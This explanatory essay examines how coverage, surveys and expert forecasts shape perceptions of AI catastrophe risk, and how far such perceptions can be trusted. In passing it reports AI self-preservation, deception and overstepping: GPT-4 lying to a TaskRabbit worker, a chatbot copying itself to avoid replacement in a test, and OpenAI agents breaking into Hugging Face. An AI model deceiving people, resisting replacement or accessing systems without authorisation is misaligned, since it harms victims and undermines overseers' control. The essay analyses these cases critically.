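The Harvard survey in March 2026, taken before and after a public event, asked directly for the probability of catastrophe. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

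The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9. The median rose more because attendees chose from seven bands, such as 40–60 per cent, and the middle person moved into the next band. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

After the talk, people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the talk, the people who knew a lot and those who knew little had given similar estimates.

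More than half of this self-selected audience put the risk at 40 per cent or higher before the talk. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the comparison. Those who skipped the second survey may have been the least impressed.

### Alarm or learning

These studies show that coverage and warnings can change some opinions, but not that they mislead people, since someone who hears a sound argument for the first time should also change their mind.

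Imagine that Nadia and Tom both read about the Hugging Face break-in and raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 10 per cent. Nadia had assumed that companies could keep their test systems isolated, and she learned that one couldn't. Tom only skimmed the article, but he slept badly because of its picture of a robot with red eyes. A survey would record the same change for both.

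Researchers could tell people like Nadia from people like Tom in several ways.

| Test | Someone who is learning | Someone who is only alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Give readers a strong or a weak argument with the same frightening picture | Changes more after the strong argument | Changes equally after both |
| Add a fact that makes the evidence weaker | Moves back | Stays alarmed |
| Ask about an unrelated danger, such as floods | Gives the same answer as before | Thinks floods more likely too |
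| Ask again a month later | Keeps the new view | Drifts back to the old one |

These tests aren't perfect. A person who learned something may forget it within a month, and most readers are probably a mixture of Nadia and Tom. But asking about other dangers can still be informative, as Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed in 1983. People who had read a short, sad newspaper report of a death gave higher estimates for many other causes of death, including causes unrelated to the report, which they can't have learned about from reading it.

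The studies of AI contain hints of both processes. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings for present harms by 0.18 points, about two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for extinction. These headlines contain little information about bias or misinformation, so readers' mood may have carried over from extinction to present harms. The effect was weaker in the third experiment.

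On the other hand, people in Hou and colleagues' catastrophe group hardly changed their views on whether AI would replace human workers, so they didn't become gloomier about everything. The Harvard results also look like learning, because people who already knew the arguments had the least to learn from the talk. But newcomers may also be easier to impress, so a weak argument could have produced the same pattern.

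The same tests would apply to reassuring news. A reader who thinks AI is safer after reading a touching story about how it helped diagnose someone's cancer may have learned little about whether anyone can control AI.

### Ghost stories from the laboratory

People can also reason well from a misleading report. The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argues that speakers and companies retell laboratory tests like ghost stories, leaving out the details that would make them less frightening.

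The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told a story on television in which GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a human through TaskRabbit and lied to him about having poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, said that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a false name and a credit card. They also communicated with the worker on its behalf. OpenAI left these details out when it told the story in its published report on GPT-4, so Harari's version was close to the company's.

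In the other example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Quanta traces this to a test in which researchers told the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and gave it an email that explained how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic report.

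Leaving out such instructions matters because they change what a test result means. Suppose a reader thinks an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, then learns that it copied itself in a test. A dangerous system would do this in 80 per cent of tests, whatever its instructions. A safe one would do it in 10 per cent if left alone, but in 60 per cent if ordered to reach its goal at any cost. A reader who doesn't know the system was given that order should put the chance that it is dangerous at 89 per cent, while one who knows should put it at 57 per cent. The omission leaves the first reader far too alarmed, despite correct reasoning.

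People who take the tests seriously can reply that the tests did happen and that Quanta could check them because the records are available. Nobody told GPT-4 to claim poor eyesight. The essay attributes the claim to GPT-4's tendency to produce plausible text, but the worker was still deceived. Sceptics can get details wrong too, as Quanta did when it had to correct its account of how the researchers had guided GPT-4.

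The essay concludes that people needn't fear that an AI will deceive or destroy them to avoid being switched off, unless someone tells it to. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without either company knowing at first. Unlike a retold laboratory story, the break-in had a real victim. It doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive, and Quanta mainly attacks the idea that AIs have such a desire. But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such stories, told Quanta that a system with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was "just role-playing".

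### Public opinion after the summer of 2026

If events shape opinion, Americans should have become more worried after the break-in. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) provides a baseline from the last week of June, a few weeks before it happened. Among American adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in August 2023. Among those under 30 it was 55 per cent, a majority for the first time, so young people's concern had been rising before the summer's incidents.

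Several organisations have asked the same question more than once, though not always at convenient times.

| What Americans said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| Named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, 2026 |
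| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

General attitudes to AI barely moved, even though most people said they had followed the news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its figure as little changed since March, which covers the whole summer. The small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance, and its August round already came after the break-in. In September, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

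People may have kept their general opinion because it depends on other things, such as jobs or the chatbot they use at work. Those who already expected AI to cause harm also had no reason to change their answer when it did.

Answers to the questions about extinction changed more, but over longer periods. The increase in worry among liberals could have happened at any time since 2023. The rise recorded by the Observatory is the best evidence that the summer mattered, but it measures what comes to people's minds and may have started before July. Quinnipiac found in September that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single poll can't show whether that level of concern was new.

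Other polls from the period also cannot separate the effect of the public warnings from that of the incidents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in October, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, so any rise in worry could reflect the warnings as much as the incidents.

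In October, Americans were more worried about AI hacking, which had already happened, than about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. People seem to have distinguished between the two risks, though they might have done so before the summer too.

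The clearest change is that Republicans and Democrats, who were about equally concerned about AI in daily life in 2025, now disagree about its dangers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a gap of 17 percentage points between liberals and conservatives, up from almost none in 2023. In another September poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

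Party loyalty is a more likely explanation for this than events alone or the amount of coverage. Both groups lived through the same events, and right-leaning outlets had written slightly more about existential danger than left-leaning ones, at least until 2024. Donald Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", which, according to Kahan's theory, should make his supporters less willing to believe them. They may also trust him more than they trust AI companies. But politicians haven't divided strictly by party. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have both called for federal action on AI.

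Separating the effect of the break-in from the effect of its coverage is harder still, because almost everyone learned about it from the news. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found a way around this problem for natural disasters. They showed in 2007 that the United States was less likely to send aid after a disaster if it happened during the Olympic Games, when the news was full of sport. Those disasters were no less serious, but fewer Americans heard about them. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI incidents if similar ones became public in weeks with a lot of other news and in weeks with little.

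## How accurate public risk perception is

Public opinion about AI shifted in 2026, but the polls cannot show whether it became more accurate. There are no statistics on AI catastrophes, but researchers can check how well people judge dangers that do have them, such as heart disease and tornadoes. They can also count how many earlier alarms about technology came true.

### Order, size and calibration

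People can be accurate about danger in three senses. They can put dangers in the right *order*, for example by rating heart disease as deadlier than snakebite. They can get the *size* right by knowing roughly how many people each danger kills. They can also be well *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often things happen. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 30 of them.

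People may get the order right and the sizes badly wrong, as in these invented figures for one country.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Road accidents | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Drowning | 300 | 800 |
| Snakebite | 3 | 200 |

The public ranks these causes of death correctly, but it thinks heart disease kills 25 times as many people as snakebite, when the true figure is more than 33,000 times. A government that divided its safety budget according to the public's estimates would spend 2.5 per cent of it on snakebite, which causes about 0.003 per cent of the deaths.

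Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### Forty-one causes of death

Real estimates look a lot like the invented ones. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, the best-known study of the subject, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told a group of people that about 50,000 Americans died in motor accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The table gives the geometric mean of 39 participants' estimates for some of those causes. This kind of average stops a few enormous guesses from dominating.

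| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People's estimates of how many deaths each cause was responsible for generally rose with the actual numbers, with a correlation of about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale. But the causes ranged from one death a year to 1.7 million, so people could achieve a high correlation just by knowing that cancer kills more people than lightning. They overestimated deaths from most of the rare causes and underestimated deaths from most of the common ones. Their estimate for heart disease was too low by a factor of 28.

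People's estimates of the number of deaths also depended on the example figure they were given. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that motor accidents caused 50,000 deaths and a second group that electrocution caused 1,000. The second group ranked the causes in almost the same order but gave lower figures for most, including 3,691 homicides instead of 8,441. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, found the same pattern when they asked how deadly various conditions were in four mathematically equivalent ways. The order hardly changed and was fairly close to the official statistics, but the estimates "varied enormously".

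Participants in the 1978 study guessed fewer than half the actual number of homicides. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted homicide as overestimated only because participants underestimated other common causes of death by even more. Yet writers often cite the study as proof that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic deaths. The local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, did report almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, though suicide killed more people.

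Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested whether the pattern holds by reanalysing the original data with later data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic causes of death too much attention, but only the Americans of the 1970s clearly overestimated them compared with undramatic ones. The later samples were small, at 45 and 85 people, and Pachur compared rankings, which can miss errors in the size of people's estimates. Still, his result weakens the idea that people's risk estimates simply reproduce the distortions in the news.

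People may be partly protected from distorted news coverage because they think of deaths they know about personally. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) compared four explanations of how people estimate how common different risks are. One of the two that fitted best was that they recall deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. A death in the family is memorable whatever caused it, so a person's own circle is a better guide to national figures than newspapers are. Personal knowledge can't help people judge the risk of an AI catastrophe in this way, because they know of it only from descriptions.

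Hertwig and colleagues also found that how well people rank risks depends on which risks they are comparing. When the list mixed diseases, accidents and natural disasters, the rank correlation between typical estimates and the actual figures was 0.93, where 1 means the order matches perfectly. It fell to 0.63 for a list of infectious diseases and 0.55 for a list of cancers. Paying people for accurate answers made no difference, which suggests that they were not just being careless.

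### When uncertainty looks like fear

People can overestimate rare dangers simply because they are unsure how common they are, even if they don't fear them. Suppose such people estimate the yearly deaths from four hazards.

| Hazard | Actual deaths | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two of the four estimates are right, one is too high and one is too low, so there is no overall bias towards alarm or calm. But averaging the estimates for rare and common hazards separately makes it look as if people exaggerate rare dangers and play down common ones. The two rarer hazards, A and B, kill 100 people each, and their estimates average 550. The two common ones, C and D, kill 1,000 each, and their estimates also average 550.

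The pattern reverses if a researcher sorts the same hazards by estimate instead. A and C, which people think are rare, kill 550 on average, so people now seem to underestimate rare dangers. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Hertwig and colleagues found the same reversal in their German data and concluded that random error accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent bias.

People who are unsure of a percentage also tend to move their answers towards the middle of the scale. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones. They made the same errors about how many Americans have a passport or own a washing machine, which hostility to minorities can't explain.

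Lena, for example, vaguely thinks an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but she has so little confidence in this estimate that she gives equal weight to a fifty-fifty chance. If she averages the two as odds (1 to 999 and 1 to 1, using the geometric mean), she gets about 1 to 32, or 3 per cent. Averaging alone raises her estimate about thirtyfold, without any influence from fear.

Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that people may have an inflated impression of how common rare things are even before being surveyed, because rare things attract attention and stay in memory. This could happen alongside the adjustment people make when they give a number.

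In 2023, Americans gave a median estimate of 15 per cent for the chance of extinction caused by AI, but this is poor evidence that they were frightened. Some may have been, but calm people who had hardly thought about the question could also have given a figure well above what they would say after reflection.

### Smokers, crime and COVID-19

A 1985 survey asked more than 3,000 Americans how many out of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The economist Kip Viscusi reported that the average answer was 43 overall and 37 among smokers. He put the true figure at between 5 and 10, and concluded that smokers overestimated the danger.

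Slovic objected that a smoker may know what happens to 100 smokers and still expect to quit before it happens to him. People who guessed that 43 of 100 smokers would get lung cancer overestimated that risk by a lot, but they may have had roughly the right idea of how dangerous smoking is. Later research on British doctors found that smoking kills about half of those who never stop, mostly through diseases other than lung cancer.

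Americans have been worse at judging whether crime is rising or falling. Violent crime fell by almost half between 1993 and 2022, according to the FBI. But in 23 of 27 Gallup polls since 1993, at least 60 per cent of adults said national crime had risen over the past year. In 2023, 77 per cent said it had risen nationally and 55 per cent said it had risen in their own area. As with causes of death, people seem to judge better when they can rely on what they see around them.

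In the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic, a survey by Gallup and the investment firm Franklin Templeton found that Americans thought people under 45 accounted for about 30 per cent of deaths from the disease. The actual figure was 2.7 per cent. They thought people aged 55 and over accounted for slightly more than half, when the actual figure was 92 per cent. Both estimates are closer to 50 per cent than the true figures are, as Guay and colleagues would predict. Even so, a young adult who believed them would greatly overestimate his own danger, and an old one might take too few precautions.

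In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the United Kingdom would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median answers were 30,000 for the experts and 25,000 for the public, and the actual number was around 75,000. For this and three other quantities, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the right answer. The experts' ranges contained it 44 per cent of the time and the public's 12 per cent.

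*Perception Gaps* cites this study as evidence that experts forecast only slightly better than other people. That is fair for forecasts of the number of deaths, but the experts were much better at recognising how little they knew. Both groups were still too confident and underestimated a disaster that had already begun.

### Whether experts judge danger better

In the late 1970s Slovic and his colleagues asked experts and ordinary Americans to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings were closely related to the number of deaths each caused, but the other participants' ratings were only loosely related to it.

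When the researchers asked directly about deaths, the people who rated nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than almost anything else on it, so getting the facts wrong doesn't seem to explain their rating. Slovic concluded that the public's idea of risk includes dread as well as deaths, so a person can worry more about a reactor than about swimming pools without misjudging how many people drown.

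This defence works only when people know the numbers and also care about other things. It doesn't apply to people who wrongly believe that floods kill more people than asthma.

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social differences that also affect how people see risk. For example, if most of the experts are men, and men generally rate dangers lower than women do, a researcher may mistake a difference between the sexes for an effect of expertise.

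Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk* that only one earlier study had directly compared the accuracy of experts and the public. That study's 15 experts came from various fields. Their estimates of deaths were closer to the true numbers than the public's, but 15 people are too few to support a general rule.

Experts are most reliable when they make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. American weather forecasters became well calibrated about rain this way. Philip Tetlock followed 284 political experts for about two decades and found that they barely outperformed simple rules such as "nothing will change". AI experts get quick feedback about whether a model works, but none about whether a future model will kill everyone, so skill at judging current models does not necessarily carry over to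 forecasting catastrophe.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

People who dismiss warnings about AI often point to earlier predictions of disaster that failed. A common example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed several million people in that decade, around a hundredth of the number he predicted. New crop varieties and better farming helped food production grow faster than the population.

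Scientists in the 1970s mostly leaned, correctly, towards predicting warming, though they are also supposed to have agreed that the Earth was about to cool. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that took no side. People who remember a false alarm are remembering press coverage, such as a 1975 *Newsweek* story about cooling.

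The year-2000 bug is harder to classify. Many computers stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Engineers reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The alarm may look foolish now because the repairs prevented thousands of such failures.

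Other people warned of real dangers and got no response. British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last kinds of asbestos in 1999. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the delay has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos. American doctors warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison the public. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

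### How the choice of cases decides the result

A few researchers have tried to count false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed authorities on regulation for claims that a government had regulated a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They found 88 such claims and judged only four to be correct. One of the four concerned the 1976 US campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner later presented the review in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency volume.

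Four of the 88 alarms, less than 5 per cent, were found to be false, but the rest were not all shown to be justified. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third "the jury is still out", according to Dialogue Earth. If all the undecided risks turned out to be harmless, false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33, or 38 per cent. Cox (2007) also objects, in *Regulatory False Positives*, that the review used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real".

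The 88 cases also included only alarms that somebody had already called false and that governments had acted on. Ehrlich's predicted famine would not count unless a government had regulated something because of it. The review is good evidence that people who complain about overregulation are often mistaken or premature, but it can't show how often a new warning is right.

The European Environment Agency's first volume of cases, in 2001, covered warnings that governments had acted on too late. The Agency's researchers looked for false alarms to include but found none they considered strong enough, edie reports. It later acknowledged this gap, and the review of 88 cases was meant to help fill it.

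The choice of cases can reverse a conclusion about how accurate alarms are. If people raise 100 alarms about new technologies, and 20 prove right and 80 wrong, a historian who studies disasters will find 20 ignored warnings that came true, while a columnist who collects failed predictions will find 80 false alarms. Both will have their facts right but reach opposite conclusions. To learn that 20 per cent of the alarms were right, someone would have to list them all before knowing how they turned out.

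The dates chosen can also determine whether a prediction proves right. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, after inflation. All five became cheaper. Three economists later tested every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won in about 60 per cent of them, yet people still cite the bet as proof that pessimists about resources are wrong.

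### What experts and the public expect from AI

AI experts are generally more hopeful than the public. A 2025 Pew report compared 1,013 American AI experts with 5,410 adults and found that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Pew drew its experts from people who had written or presented work at AI conferences, and they may have chosen the field because they already believed in it. The question was also about AI's overall effect, not the chance of a catastrophe.

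*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares the German public's ratings of 71 possible developments in AI with those of 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. The likelihood scale runs from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
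| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| drives cars independently | +60 | +69 |

The experts were far more confident that AI would not destroy humanity so soon. But the public's answer of −20 is near the middle of the scale, where unsure people tend to answer, so it may reflect ignorance more than alarm. The scale also doesn't measure probability. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so only about 25 experts will have rated each one.

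Both the experts and the public rated an AI that knows everything about them as riskier for them personally than an AI that destroys humanity (74 against 31 among the experts, 61 against 42 among the public). Nothing could be worse for a person than the destruction of humanity, so participants must have been considering how unlikely it seemed, even though another question already covered likelihood.

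AI researchers and the public don't always disagree. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems might be able to feel and perceive. The median researcher put the chance of this happening by 2034 at 25 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at 30 per cent. They differed more about what to do, with 41 per cent of the public and 17 per cent of the researchers agreeing that developers should never choose to build such systems. Experts and the public can therefore differ in their attitudes while having similar expectations, though those expectations could both be wrong.

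Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are less reassuring than their general optimism suggests. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent, though the outcome should be less likely with one specific cause than with any AI-related cause. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part.

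The same experts gave inconsistent dates. They saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, they said 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Experts on AI are evidently as sensitive to wording as the people who guessed at causes of death, and their 5 per cent is a rough expression of concern rather than a measurement.

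### Which forecasts anyone can score

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked against what happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability of several AI milestones, including an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

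One way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the specialists about 0.84, so both did much worse than if they had said 50 per cent. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters by more.

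The Institute has since set up a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts expected much faster progress than the public did. In 2026 the Institute reported that, judging by recent test results, even its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, the public underestimated it even more, whereas critics of media hype would expect the public to overestimate it.

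AI experts have also overestimated progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but radiologists are still in demand. AI systems often do well on tests long before they can replace a person at work, so a forecaster who correctly predicted how AI would do in the mathematics contest may still be wrong about its effect on the economy.

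No such check exists for extinction. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median specialist put it at 3 per cent. These forecasts can be scored only if people are still alive in 2101, and in that case both will look good, with Brier scores close to zero.

Forecasts of extinction over the century can be tested only once, whereas a weather forecaster can be tested 100 times in four months. Even 100 repetitions of the century would not fully settle the argument between the superforecasters and the specialists. If the superforecasters were right, there would be a 68 per cent chance that all 100 passed without extinction, and if the specialists were right, the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

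The Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on questions settled in the first three years and their estimates of risk over the rest of the century. The specialists' smaller error on the Olympiad is therefore not a strong reason to trust their estimate of extinction.

Forecasters can still agree in advance on events that would change their minds. In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent in the worried group and about 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. Both groups thought it would be informative if, before 2030, independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected this finding to close only a small part of the gap between them.

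## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, so critics often judge such forecasts by their origins. They argue that if vanity or a film made someone believe in an AI catastrophe, other people can ignore the belief. Philosophers have worked out fairly precisely what a debunking argument of this kind must show, but they disagree about how often one succeeds.

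### The steps of the argument

Every belief has a cause, so finding the cause of a belief does not by itself count against it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who remembers that a man's new baby is named Owen and so believes the baby is a boy. The memory caused the belief and is also a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that a belief chosen by flipping a coin would be unjustified, because how the coin lands has no connection with the truth. He calls causes like this "off track" and includes self-interest, vanity and pessimism among them. One of his examples is a doting mother who admires everything her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

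Greta, a hypothetical researcher, warns in public that AI may destroy humanity. A full debunking argument against her would go like this:

1. Greta believes in the danger because she enjoys the attention it brings her.
2. She would enjoy the attention, and hold the belief, whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. She has no independent support for the belief.
4. So her belief is unjustified.

The conclusion follows if the three claims before it are true. But it concerns only Greta and doesn't show that AI is safe. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether it is raining in Lisbon has no good reason for his answer, but it may still be raining there. Kahane stresses that debunking arguments are purely negative, because showing that a belief is unjustified does not justify believing the opposite.

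A critic who concludes that AI is harmless because Greta is vain commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating a claim as false (or true) merely because of where it came from. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that her husband says so only because he is a man. The father is right, but Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent whose motives they can explain.

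In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis argued that people should show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is wrong. His example is a man who thinks he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic. His wishes don't matter if the arithmetic is right, but they may help to explain the mistake if it is wrong.

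C. S. Lewis argued that one should show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. This rule is harder to follow when there is no agreed way to check the belief, as with AI risk, or when most people can't check it themselves.

### Testing the argument on doom belief

Critics rarely have good evidence about what caused a particular person's belief, and the research on status and films provides little such evidence.

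A belief can also have a real cause that is too remote to count against it. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which casts no doubt on the theory of relativity. A girl who sees *The Terminator* at twelve may study computer science because of it and decide twenty years later, after reading the research, that AI is dangerous. The film explains her career better than her conclusion. Kahane argues that to debunk a belief, a critic has to show that a cause that doesn't track the truth ruled out any influence that would have led the person to it.

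That is difficult to show when motive and evidence both influence someone. Greta may enjoy attention and also follow safety tests closely. Suppose she lowers her p(doom) from 30 to 15 per cent after a new method of controlling AI does well. A lower number will probably win her fewer interviews, so vanity can't fully explain the change.

Bengio changed his mind about the danger from AI in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. He'd had the same career to protect for years, so the change suggests that he was responding to evidence. But the public also became much more interested in warnings that year, so a critic could say that his incentives had changed too.

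A motive may also explain only part of a belief. If vanity raised Greta's estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, it would be twice what it should be, but she would still have good reason to think the danger is substantial.

A believer who can state an argument for the danger and defend it against objections has independent support for the belief, and many people who warn of the danger have done this in print. A critic may reply that vanity produced the arguments too, and Kahane accepts that this can happen. If vanity led Greta to look for good reasons, and she now believes because of those reasons, her belief is justified. But if vanity also determines what she accepts as a reason, her belief is unjustified even when one of her arguments happens to be good. Other people can still examine that argument and may be justified in accepting it, whatever her motives.

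The debunking argument works better against people who can't say why they hold a belief. They probably include many members of the public who fear AI and many who are sure it is harmless.

Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. He is writing about moral intuitions, but estimates of p(doom) have a similar weakness. Greta may have careful arguments that an AI system could escape human control, but only a hunch that p(doom) is 20 per cent rather than 5. A bias could easily influence that hunch, so her number is easier to debunk than her claim that the danger exists.

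### When to doubt one's own belief

People who learn where their own beliefs came from also have to decide whether that origin counts against the beliefs. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. Philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, but he was disturbed that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

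The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone whose belief came from an irrelevant influence can simply feel lucky, provided his reasons are good. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let people ignore even the clearest signs of error. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, although hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

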